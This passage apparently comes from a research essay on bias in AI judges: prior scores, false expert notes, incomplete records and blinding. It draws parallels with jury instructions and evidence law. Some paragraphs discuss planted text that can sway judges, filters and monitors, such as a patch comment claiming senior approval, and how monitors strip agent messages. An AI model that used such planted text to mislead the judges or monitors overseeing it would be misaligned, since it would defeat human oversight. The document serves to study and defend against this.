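| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
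| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model whose 95% interval for the score includes zero, though the intervals for two others barely exclude it. Scores fell less for code reviews (0.05 on average) than for the other three types of task (about 0.3).

Nobody told the judges that the earlier scores were random, and a real score might have deserved a little weight. The changes in the judges' scores also reflect the whole block of history, including the attempt number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The average was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

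### A warning with mixed results

The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they warned the model to judge only by the rubric and to disregard "any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata". In the other, they told it to analyse each criterion separately, step by step, before scoring.

They tested both on a single summary and on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which GPT-4.1 had to sort into three categories. Human reviewers had already labelled the messages, and an older classifier had sorted 219 correctly and 222 wrongly. Any earlier label included in a prompt was wrong. The table shows how much the earlier score or label changed the results under each version of the prompt.

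| Material and measure | Plain prompt | Warning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: average score | −0.429 | −0.457 | −0.633 |
| 219 messages first sorted correctly: accuracy | −7.76 points | 0.00 points | −5.48 points |
| 222 messages first sorted wrongly: share corrected | −10.4 points | −7.2 points | −14.4 points |

The warning had mixed results. On the summary, it failed to reduce the effect, and step-by-step reasoning enlarged it. The warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages and part of the damage on the other 222. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) mention only the failure in their survey of earlier research and don't mention the improvement until their discussion.

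The finding that the warning failed on the summary depends on an unusual check, which was to give GPT-4.1 the warning when there was no earlier score to ignore. This raised its average from 4.25 under the plain prompt to 4.50. When the earlier score was present, the warning raised the average from 3.82 to 4.04. The warning seems to have made GPT-4.1 more generous in general, so the gap between the two conditions stayed as wide as before. By the formula used for mock jurors, which compares the 4.04 with the 4.25 from the plain prompt, the warning removed 53% of the effect. Courts have no equivalent of the check, since a trial judge can hardly tell jurors to disregard something they never heard.

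The warning did change how GPT-4.1 used the earlier score. Under the plain prompt, the new score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier one. With the warning, the new score stayed about the same whatever the earlier score was, but it was still lower than when the prompt contained no earlier score.

The warning's success on the messages was also limited. Of the 163 verdicts that were correct with the warning and no earlier label, seven became wrong when an earlier label was added, compared with 17 of 167 under the plain prompt. Other verdicts changed from wrong to correct, so the average effect under the warning was zero. With so few messages, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 5. Both tests also used only one model, and the test of scores used only one text.

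### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tested whether AI judges need an instruction to ignore prejudicial information when they have tools to check the work themselves. The test used about 980 agent runs from five datasets, covering software bugs, command-line tasks, file organisation, databases and web research. Four AI judges first decided whether each run had succeeded. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

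| AI judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

The paper's headline figure is that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, which matches the average of Opus 4.7's rates on the five datasets. Rates on individual datasets varied much more. Qwen3-235B changed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%) on database tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 changed 3% on software bugs. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the one the note misled most often, so accuracy without the note is a poor guide to how well a judge resists it. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the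 runs in two of the datasets, which may have made it less likely to rule against them.

Even when the reviewer admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent "might not" have finished, the judges changed 8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 26% after the confident expert's note.

To find out which words mattered, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible errors and asked which ones each run contained. They then claimed in the prompt that the run contained all of them, and counted how many errors the judge marked that it hadn't marked before.

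| Wording of the claim | Share of remaining errors marked |
|---|---|
| From a domain expert | 80% |
| From a reviewer | 69% |
| From nobody in particular | 62% |
| From an automated checker | 54% |
| From an earlier AI judge | 38% |
| "Definitely" | 62% |
| "Likely" | 41% |
| "Possibly" | 22% |

Notes that asked the judge to check for the errors, instead of asserting them, had less effect, at 22% to 24%. All the runs in this test had failed, and no answer key listed the true errors, so some of the extra marks may have been correct. Still, Sonnet 4.6 gave more weight to confident claims and to sources that people would also consider more authoritative.

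### How the judges gave in

Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them Opus 4.7, compare each judge's reasoning with and without the note and sort the harmful flips into three groups. One group is over-trust, in which the judge investigates properly and reaches the correct conclusion, then abandons it. In the earlier case of the 200 database rows, the judge wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's.

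In hallucination, the judge invents a reason for the new verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it, claiming that the real test would look in a different folder. In under-investigation, the judge stops looking too soon. One agent had to analyse a company database with 240,124 current salaries but built a toy table of 12 rows and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge compared the table with the database and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted the real records, and gave 95.

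Three human annotators checked 97 of the flips and also attributed most of them (73%) to over-trust. They counted 9 cases of hallucination, compared with the models' 26, so the published hallucination figures are probably too high.

The two Claude judges gave in more often on runs where they took more steps, but the two open models gave in less often on their longer runs. Extra investigation need not be the cause, since difficult cases may both need more steps and leave more room for doubt. But the over-trust cases show that asking a judge to look harder will often not address the problem, because the judge already had the evidence it needed.

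### Four remedies for the note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first, a guard, was a single line warning the judge that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and telling it to reach its own conclusion. The second, an evidence checklist, made the judge give a specific observation for every requirement. The third was a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs, which included ignoring claims that an expert had already reviewed the work. The fourth was a second pass, without tools, that reversed failing verdicts unless they cited a specific observed failure.

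| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line guard | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Advice from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass on failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The guard required the fewest resources and prevented the most harmful flips, but it also prevented 60% of the corrections. The checklist prevented only about a third of the corrections, but it barely reduced the harm, probably because a judge can cite real evidence and still interpret it to suit the note. The second pass preserved nearly all the corrections but did little to reduce the harm, and by design it could not catch runs that the judge had wrongly passed.

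The 18% starting rate is higher than the 11% calculated from the counts for Sonnet 4.6 across the same five datasets, and the paper does not explain why. The changes between rows are therefore more useful than the rates themselves. Brown and colleagues also wrote the guard knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so a developer who had to anticipate every kind of prejudicial context would probably do worse.

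### An irrelevant image

An instruction to ignore information can fail even when the information does not push the judge towards any answer. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen AI judges 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket". The judges used four labels to rate how literal or figurative each phrase was. Some prompts included an image of the meaning used in the sentence, and others included an image of the opposite meaning. The researchers told the judges to ignore the image.

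Adding an image that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that contradicted it changed 19.4%. GPT-5.2 changed about 10%, while the weakest model, Qwen2-VL-7B, changed about 40%. The images do not appear to have persuaded the judges of the meaning they showed, because when the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in that direction. The images changed which sentences the judges labelled correctly but barely changed average agreement with human annotators, which was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a contradictory one.

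Most of the changes were fairly small. Among the seven judges that came closest to human performance, 71% of the label changes between the two images stayed on the same side of the line between literal and figurative. The researchers call every change an error, but a label can change from wrong to right, and the steady average suggests that many did. They had no comparable figure for people because each annotator saw a sentence only once.

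The study shows that the image still influenced the judges despite the instruction, but not how much the instruction helped. Removing the instruction while keeping the image changed 11.6% of the labels, so the judges did react to the instruction. Measuring its benefit would require comparing the image's effect with and without the instruction. The researchers ran both versions but report only that the pattern was similar.

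### A true but incomplete record

Shah and colleagues tested a more ordinary source of error, a record with missing entries. Internet engineers publish technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and newer RFCs often replace older ones. The researchers wrote answers that cited replaced RFCs and asked four AI judges whether the answers were still valid. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new RFCs, and a line from a record showing whether the old RFC was still in force.

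When the record was correct, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the outdated documents as current. They also tried describing the gap as "no replacement recorded", labelling the line an unverified note from an automated tagger, and warning that the record omitted some replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

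| AI judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini recognised 23 of the outdated citations from the documents alone, but missed 22 of those when it also saw the record. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true, yet it misled the judges almost as badly as "in force" did. With the warning, three judges caught most of the outdated citations that the record had made them miss, but the warning helped Gemma much less. Claude, one of the three, had missed only eight because of the record, and its improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

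The warning also led the judges to object to correct answers again. The researchers had included 48 correct answers citing documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these without the record, none with it, and 8 after the warning was added. Gemini wrongly objected to 6, none, and 6. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

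That conclusion is doubtful, because an "in force" line looks the same whether the document is current or its replacement is missing from the record. A judge that properly trusts the line less will object more often in both cases. With half the replacements missing, a replaced document had a 50% chance of an "in force" line, while a current one always had it, so seeing the line should have halved the odds of replacement. If the documents alone made replacement 90% likely, the line should have lowered that only to 82%. A judge that knew how many entries were missing would have behaved much as it did without the record, which is roughly what GPT-5.5 and Gemini did. Before the warning, they had no reason to suspect the record, so trusting it was defensible.

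Judges can also give too little weight to information in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that were told to grade answers against a reference answer, which the researchers had swapped for a different one. When the new reference contradicted what the judges had learned in training, they often ignored it and relied on their own knowledge. They graded almost as accurately as with the original when the new reference matched their existing beliefs. So a judge may be easier to mislead about the status of an obscure technical document than about a fact it already knows.

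### Causes in models and in people

Some of the explanations for jurors' behaviour also seem to apply to AI judges. Mock jurors ignored a recording more readily when told it was unreliable than when told the police had obtained it illegally. Three of the four AI judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment also recovered after learning that the record was unreliable. In both cases, the instruction supplied a fact that weakened the evidence, so following it did not require pretending that the evidence was weaker than it was.

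AI judges also reinterpret other evidence to fit what they have been told, much as a juror who has heard a confession may see nervousness as guilt. In one of Brown and colleagues' cases, an agent had to identify musical instruments in a museum. It called one a "huqin", a family of Chinese fiddles, while the museum used the more specific name "erhu". The judge passed this answer as close enough when it had no note about the agent's work. When a note said the work was incomplete, the judge found the same facts on the same pages but called the answer incorrect. Telling the judge to ignore the note after it has formed this view might not undo the note's effect, though none of these studies tested a late instruction.

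There is no evidence that models resent being told to ignore something. On the summary, the shift was slightly larger with the warning than without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the other warnings mostly reduced the effect or left it unchanged. None of the studies compared a mild instruction with a forceful one, the comparison researchers used to look for resentment in jurors.

Models may use information they should ignore for a different reason. Developers usually put it in the prompt alongside the instructions, so a model could take its presence as a sign that it matters, while a juror who overhears a remark in a corridor has no such reason to think the court wants it used. The strongest version of the false expert claim had almost twice as much effect in the system prompt, where developers set out the judge's task, as in a single message within the agent's transcript.

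Telling a language model to disregard information also leaves that information in place. The model computes its answer from all the text it is given, so the instruction can only counteract the influence of the earlier score. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) looked for that influence inside a model in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They asked, for example, whether Norway had more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it had. Across 100 questions and 11 models, the suggested or irrelevant numbers clearly affected the answers to between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model.

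The researchers traced the effect on ten affected questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 32 layers. They corrupted the model's internal signals and restored them one at a time to see which brought back the original answer. The signals at the suggested number mattered mainly before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning can dilute it. But the number's influence may have moved to other positions in the text, and ten questions in one small model are a narrow basis for a general account. The researchers also did not trace what happens when the prompt tells the model to ignore the number.

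In their tests, simply asking two models to think carefully slightly increased the share of affected questions in both. A longer procedure, in which the model first set out its own standard, reduced the share from 35% to 25% in Llama but left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40%. Models built to reason had the lowest rates, at 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o had a rate of 27% without a reasoning mode. Reasoning can evidently help, but on the summary it made GPT-4.1's scores depend more on the earlier score. A model can use the extra steps to examine the answer or to justify the score it has already seen.

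### When an instruction seems to help

Instructions worked best when they named the information to ignore. The one-line guard, which named earlier reviews and stated outcomes, prevented far more harmful flips than the general demand for evidence. Asking a model to think carefully, without naming anything to ignore, did not help. A developer should therefore write "ignore the earlier judge's score" and not just "be objective".

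The type of answer may also matter, since the same warning failed when the judge gave a score from 0 to 5 but worked when it chose among three categories. A judge can lower a score by half a point without contradicting anything it has observed, but changing a category usually requires reading the message differently. Clear evidence should help for a similar reason, because a passing test or a row count gives the judge facts to check the claim against. Sonnet 4.6 was most stable on software bugs, where it could run code.

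These patterns come from a few experiments, none of which varied the conditions separately, and there are exceptions. Omar and colleagues named the image exactly and asked for a category, yet about a fifth of the labels changed, perhaps because the four labels involved fine distinctions on which people also disagreed. Opus 4.7 abandoned 37% of its correct verdicts on software bugs even though it could run code. A developer should test an instruction on the judge and task it is meant for, both with and without the unwanted information, to avoid mistaking a general change in the judge's generosity for a reduction in bias.

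### Calibrating a judge to earlier opinions

Brown and colleagues argue that judges should be calibrated to earlier opinions rather than made to ignore them all. They found that about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the web page was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and accepted it. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy and saw that the film was not on the list. The other helpful flips came from a new interpretation of the same evidence or from deference that happened to be right.

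Whether the guard is worthwhile depends on how often the notes are right. Let $q$ be that probability, and suppose that it is the same whether or not the judge's own verdict is correct. If notes that agree with the judge change nothing, and $H$ and $G$ are the harmful and helpful flip rates when a note contradicts it, the earlier formula for the change in accuracy becomes

$$qG(1-a)-(1-q)Ha.$$

The table applies this to Sonnet 4.6's flip rates, where $a$, its accuracy without a note, is set at 75%. The last column shows what would happen if the judge copied every note.

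| Notes that are right | Note shown | Note shown with guard | Note copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 points | −0.4 points | −25 points |
| 70% | +1.2 points | +1.0 points | −5 points |
| 90% | +5.4 points | +2.3 points | +15 points |

The guard improves accuracy only if fewer than about 68% of the notes are right. Without it, the judge trusts the notes too much when half of them are wrong, and far too little when 90% are right. The judges in the experiment couldn't tell these situations apart because they knew only that an expert was confident, which in most workplaces would be a good reason to reconsider.

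A developer could tell the judge how reliable the source has been, for example, that this reviewer was right about 70 of the last 100 runs. None of these studies tested this. Shah and colleagues' warning comes closest, and the results were encouraging for every judge except Gemma. The developer would still need past runs with known outcomes, and the judge may not give the 70% figure the right weight.

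The calculation also makes earlier opinions look more useful than they often are. Reviewers and AI judges tend to find the same cases difficult, so a reviewer is less likely to be right when the judge is wrong. Many pipelines also use a second judge to get an independent opinion, and if that judge sees the first verdict, agreement between the two means less, even if the second judge becomes more accurate on average. Calibration is worth the effort when a source has a good record and access to something the judge cannot see. It doesn't help with a random score or a warning about retraining, which should get zero weight, because deleting the line achieves exactly that.

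## Removing information before the judge sees it

Deleting a line from a prompt affects only that line, but making a model harder to influence can also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often six models changed their answers to factual questions when a user contradicted them and when a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or a tool result, did so. The researchers then tried to reduce deference to the user, mainly with system prompts that mentioned only the user. The models deferred less to the user but also to the trustworthy sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four leading models and 0.90 for two small open ones). A developer who deletes a reviewer's remark avoids this risk but has to decide what to delete and make sure that no trace of it remains.

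### Leaving out a field

Information stored in its own field, such as an earlier score or the author's name, is the easiest to remove, because the program that fills in the prompt template can leave that field out. Giving the program a list of permitted fields is safer than giving it a list of forbidden ones, because new fields in the database then stay out of the prompt until a developer decides to include them.

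A stray field in the input can affect a judge's verdict, as happened in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether AI judges notice when an AI-written medical note leaves something out. To build an answer key, the researchers had one model list the facts in each consultation's transcript and other models check the list. Some transcripts came from recordings of actors playing patients, and these had a header describing the patient's complaint. The header came from the actor's briefing card, so it could differ from what the actor had told the doctor. It contributed to the rejection of five fact lists. After the researchers removed it from every input, all five passed, but total rejections fell only from 13 to 11 out of 57, so at least three lists that had passed before must have failed on the new run.

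Courts also try to keep inadmissible evidence from reaching the jury at all. Rule 103(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires judges to conduct jury trials, as far as practicable, so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury by any means. The rule covers questions as well as answers, because a lawyer who asks a witness about a failed lie-detector test reveals it to the jury even if the witness never replies.

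An AI judge that can search the project's files or query its database may also find the earlier score there, even if the prompt leaves it out. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines the similar problem of letting a coding agent work on a program without reading part of its source code. An instruction file telling the agent what not to read "enforces nothing". The coding tool Cursor lets users list files to hide from its agent, but its documentation warns that the agent's terminal can still reach them. The paper concludes that an effective check would have to run whenever a program opens a file and take into account which program will use the contents. Developers of an AI judge can more simply run it on a separate copy of the project that never contained the score.

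### Replacing names with codes

Sometimes a judge has to tell several people, companies or models apart without knowing who they are. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, describes a procedure for this. It was developed for a system that uses a language model to choose genes as targets for cancer drugs. The concern was that the model would favour famous genes because of what it had read in training, even when told to use only the data supplied. The procedure has six steps:

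1. Find the columns that contain names, such as genes, companies or authors.
2. Give every name a code, such as "Gene_001", and use the same code wherever that name appears.
3. Look for other details that could reveal a name, and rescale them, group them into ranges or remove them.
4. Shuffle the rows and write the prompt, keeping the measurements, units and column headings.
5. Run the blinded prompt in a fresh session and a version with the real names in another, then compare the results.
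6. Turn the codes back into names.

For each of four cancers, Claude ranked the best 20 of 100 candidate genes, once with their names shown and once with codes in place of the names. The two lists shared 84% of their genes on average, so hiding the names changed about three of the 20. Both versions included all 11 genes that approved drugs already target, which is reassuring but leaves no room for the named list to show an advantage.

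In a second test, the model chose the 20 best-value companies from about 500 in the S&P 500 share index. Over five runs, the blinded and unblinded lists shared 13 companies on average, so seven changed. Neither test compared two runs with the same kind of prompt, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Cuccarese argues that the changes in the share test were systematic, partly because two insurers ranked higher in four of the five runs when the companies were named. But if each company were equally likely to move up or down, each would have a 19% chance of moving up at least four times, and with so many companies, a few would do so by luck.

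For example, the gene KRAS ranked first for colorectal cancer under its own name and fifth as "Gene_088". When given the name, the model cited the gene's "proven therapeutic tractability", which it could not have learned from the data. That outside knowledge was correct, since drugs against some forms of KRAS exist. Cuccarese therefore claims only that comparing named and blinded rankings shows how far the model relied on the data, not that blinded rankings are better.

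The KRAS example also suggests that the blinding may have failed. Cuccarese warns that a mutation rate of 42% is enough to identify KRAS in colorectal cancer, yet the model's explanation of the blinded ranking cites a rate of 42.1%. According to a comparison of the two explanations, both mentioned a mutation hotspot at a particular position in the gene, and the blinded one referred to mutations in a named part of the protein. None of the seven measurements listed for each gene contains this information. Either the prompt included more than those measurements, or the model had identified the gene.

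Hiding names can also remove useful information. A chemical name may describe a molecule's structure, and the ending "-mab" identifies a drug as an antibody. Cuccarese advises against blinding when the task needs the model's background knowledge, as a literature review does, and suggests blinding a model wherever one would blind a human analyst.

For the shop's code patch, a code such as "Author_07" has no advantage over leaving the name out, because the AI judge sees only one patch. A permanent code could even do harm if one session covers many patches, because poor earlier work by Author_07 may bias the judge against later patches. Codes are useful when a judge compares several authors' work, and using new codes for each comparison prevents a reputation from building up. The patch's style may still reveal its author, much as the mutation rate can reveal the gene.

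### Having a model rewrite the file

Unwanted information often sits in the middle of ordinary text, where a program can't find it by its field name. A reviewer may describe a reproducible fault and call the author careless in the same sentence. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed having a language model remove such material. Let $x$ be the original text. The model first receives $x$ with an instruction to extract the unbiased part, and writes a new version $x'$. It then answers from $x'$ alone:

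$$x'\sim \text{LLM}(P(x)),\qquad y\sim \text{LLM}(x'),$$

where $P$ adds the instruction and $y$ is the answer.

Weston and Sukhbaatar tested the method on 200 trivia questions with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. Each question came with a hesitant opinion from the user, who suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. The last column of the table applies the formula used earlier for mock jurors.

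| What the model received | Accuracy | Share of the opinion's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Question with opinion | 62.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% | 46% |
| Rewritten text and the original | 74.5% | 61% |
| Rewritten text only | 80.3% | 91% |
| Question without opinion | 82.0% | 100% |

Rewriting worked much better than the instruction, and the 46% figure overstates how well the instruction worked. Without any suggestion from the user, the model was right 82% of the time. With the instruction, it was right 92% of the time when the user suggested the right answer and 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one. The user's opinion therefore still had a strong effect in both directions, which partly cancelled out in the average. Rewriting removed nearly all of this effect, including the improvement from correct suggestions.

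The rewriting model also changed things it should have kept. In one published example, a question about which American actor plays in a band became "Who performs with the band Dogstar?", which has several correct answers because the band has several members. The original wording remained elsewhere in the rewritten text, and the model answered correctly. But if a rewriter shortened "stop two charges when a customer presses Pay twice" to "stop extra charges", the AI judge would assess the patch against a different task.

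In another experiment, the model commented on short arguments after the user had said, for example, "I like this argument." GPT-4 scored the comments' neutrality from 0 to 5. The average score was 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that besides removing the remark, rewriting may have toned down the arguments, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to judge them. The higher score could instead come from the request for an unbiased answer, which accompanied the rewritten text but not the version without a remark.

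These experiments tested one old model on answering questions, so the percentages should not be applied to current AI judges. Weston and Sukhbaatar also warn that the method sometimes fails and that weaker models may cut off long passages while copying them. To reduce computation, they suggest having the model list only the parts to remove. That would also be safer for judging, because a program could delete the listed passages and leave every other word unchanged.

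### Separating the gatekeeper from the decider

In the trivia experiment, accuracy was 5.8 points lower when the original text remained beside the rewritten one. With 200 questions, the size of that difference is uncertain, but a drop would be expected if a model can't fully set aside an opinion still in its prompt. Wistrich and colleagues found that trial judges who sit without a jury often have the same difficulty. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška argued that excluding evidence makes most sense in a divided court, where the trial judge screens the evidence and the jury decides the facts.

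*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) provides some indirect support for splitting the work between two model calls. The researchers had models use background text that did not contain the answer to rewrite unclear exam questions. Rewriting in a separate call raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points on average, but rewriting and answering in a single call lost the benefit. The rewriting was meant to clarify the questions, so the study shows only that a model may do better when it rewrites and answers in separate calls.

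An AI system can separate screening from judging more easily than a court can. The same model can screen the file in one session and judge it in another, since the second session receives only what the software passes on. The separation fails if the screening session adds a comment such as "removed a negative review", or if an agent that has already read the names also does the blinded ranking.

The gatekeeper is also exposed to everything it filters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for bias by altering pairs of answers in ways that were meant to be superficial, such as adding a confident tone. Some of the changes could alter an answer's meaning or even make the worse answer the better one. For some types of bias, the researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the altered pairs again, and kept only those where it still agreed with the original human preference.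 This removes pairs in which the change really reversed the order, but also pairs in which it merely fooled Gemini. The finished test may therefore lack some of the most misleading examples.

Planted text can influence a model that is meant to remove it, just as it can influence the judge. A program that removes material by type doesn't interpret the words, so they can't affect what it removes. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its monitor's input in this way, which also removes the useful ones.

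### When the gap gives away the answer

A visible gap can reveal the missing information. After *Bruton*, prosecutors who wanted to use one defendant's confession in a joint trial often hid the other defendant's name. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how well they had to hide it. Anthony Bell had confessed to taking part in a fatal beating with Kevin Gray and a third man. At the joint trial of Bell and Gray, a detective read the confession aloud and said "deleted" in place of the other two names. The prosecutor immediately asked whether the police had been able to arrest Gray after receiving this information, and the detective said yes.

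The Court held that the confession was still too prejudicial to use against Gray. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a juror who wondered about the missing name need only look at the other defendant, and that the instruction not to use the confession against that defendant would explain the gap. The deletion could also draw attention to the name. Learned Hand had written in his 1956 decision that blacking out a name would have "underscored the answer". In the version read to the jury, Bell was asked who was in the group and answered, "Me, deleted, deleted, and a few other guys." Breyer suggested that the detective could have said "Me and a few other guys" instead.

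A later case concerned a less obvious substitution. According to Justia's *Samia v. United States* (2023), prosecutors tried three men together for the contract killing of an estate agent. Carl Stillwell had admitted being in the van where she died, but said that Adam Samia had shot her. A federal agent described this confession to the jury, calling Samia the "other person" instead of naming him. SCOTUSblog's *Samia v. United States* records that the Court allowed this by six votes to three. The altered confession did not accuse Samia directly, and the trial judge had told the jury to consider it only against Stillwell. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, pointing out that other evidence at the trial made it clear who the other person was. SCOTUSblog quotes her as seeing not "a lick of difference" between the effect of this confession and the one in *Gray*.

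Leaving the line "Prior score: [removed]" in a prompt repeats the mistake in *Gray*. If the pipeline asks for a second opinion only when the first score is low, the AI judge can learn almost as much from that line as from the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that even calling a text a revision can lower the score GPT-4.1 gives it. The developer should therefore remove the label along with the value, and keep the prompt's layout the same whether or not an earlier score exists.

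*Samia* illustrates the problem that a neutral label can hide a name while the rest of the file reveals it. The Court could accept that risk as a matter of law. Engineers can measure it by asking a model to pick the author of a blinded file from ten candidates. If the model is right 60% of the time, instead of the 10% expected by chance, the file still identifies the author. A paired test can then show whether this affects the verdict.

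A drawback of Breyer's solution is that "Me and a few other guys" is not quite what Bell said, and a listener would not know that anyone had changed it. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the Court had never before endorsed altering a statement except by deleting words and showing the deletion. A similar concern applies to the test log. If a program cuts 20 tests without marking the gap, the AI judge may treat the log as complete, just as the judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment relied on a record with missing entries. Developers should remove a prejudicial field without a trace, but mark any cut in evidence that the judge relies on to be complete.

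### Checking that the blind holds

Fox and colleagues built a check of this kind into their software. One of their systems lists the facts in a medical consultation and then looks for each one in the note. The model that makes the list must not see the note, because it might then overlook whatever the note omits. The functions that write its prompt therefore receive only the transcript. The program also takes three 120-character passages from every note for that consultation, at the beginning, middle and end, and searches the finished prompt for them. If it finds one, it stops the run. It found none in the 74 calls it checked in the main test.

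Fox and colleagues also hid the facts' grades for clinical importance, which another model had already assigned, from the model that looks for each fact in the note. They did this in case it searched harder for the facts marked critical. They sell evaluation software and designed the system themselves, but they published the code and prompts, so others can inspect the safeguard.

Searching the prompt for copied text works well for a long note. It would miss a paraphrase, and it is useless for an earlier score of 2, since the digit 2 may appear anywhere in a prompt. A developer can instead build the prompt twice, once with an earlier score of 1 and once with 5, and compare the two texts. Any difference means the earlier score affects the prompt, and the comparison requires no calls to a model. The comparison would miss a score that the agent mentions in its own explanation, because changing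 the stored value wouldn't change that sentence.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine models describe short animations of moving triangles. Three AI judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles and how well it fitted the animation. The researchers used two software barriers, which they call firewalls. One kept the tested models from opening the judges' files, and the other replaced each tested model's name with a meaningless code before the judges saw it. Some judges came from the same companies as the models they scored and might still have favoured a familiar style, so the researchers marked those pairings and analysed them separately.

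The judges did see the correct category of each animation, for example that it showed one triangle deceiving another, along with a description of what happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore declined to call the arrangement double-blind. The judges needed this information to assess whether a description fitted the animation, and human raters in the original psychology study had also received it. But knowing the category could lead a judge to read intention into a vague description. Intention and fit are scored separately, so one judge could rate intention without seeing the category, and another could see the category and rate fit.

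An earlier version of the judges' prompt also included the average score for people's descriptions of each animation. The study was meant to compare the models with people, so including these averages made the comparison partly circular, and the researchers removed them after an audit. The firewalls could not have caught the error because the prompt's designers included the averages deliberately.

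Some checks can't be blind. A physician who co-wrote the clinical study reviewed 24 of the system's decisions, such as the rejection of a faulty test case, and agreed with all of them. The physician had to see each decision to review it, so Fox and colleagues call these results endorsements and keep them separate from blind measurements. When the same physician graded the importance of 20 facts without seeing the system's grades, 14 grades matched exactly. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show how much seeing the decisions affected the physician's agreement, but labelling the two kinds of result lets readers allow for any effect.

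### Unwanted text inside the item

Removing a passage from the work being judged changes the work. A program could strip every comment from the shop's patch, including one that claims a senior engineer has approved it. If the judge only has to decide whether the patch stops double charges, it may lose little. But if it must also decide whether other programmers could maintain the code, the comments are part of what it has to assess. In some languages, special comments also change how tools process the program.

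The test log has the same problem because the program under test can print text into it. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the judge only structured results, such as each test's name and whether it passed, from a test runner that the agent can't modify. The judge then doesn't see the error messages that might explain a failure. Often no part of the patch itself can be safely removed, so the judge has to read all of it, including any planted text.

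### Sorting the case file

Most of the seven items can now be sorted, on the assumption that the only question is whether the patch fixes the bug.

| Item | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The task | Pass | The judge can't assess the patch without it |
| 2. The patch | Pass unchanged | It is the work under judgment |
| 3. The test log | Pass, and mark the test the agent wrote | It is the best evidence of what the program does |
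| 4. The agent's explanation | Disputed | It may direct the judge to the right lines, or simply persuade |
| 5. The earlier score | Disputed, but withhold by default | It probably repeats evidence the judge already has |
| 6. The author | Withhold | It adds little to the patch and the log, and brings in reputation |
| 7. The consequence | Withhold | It has no bearing on the bug |

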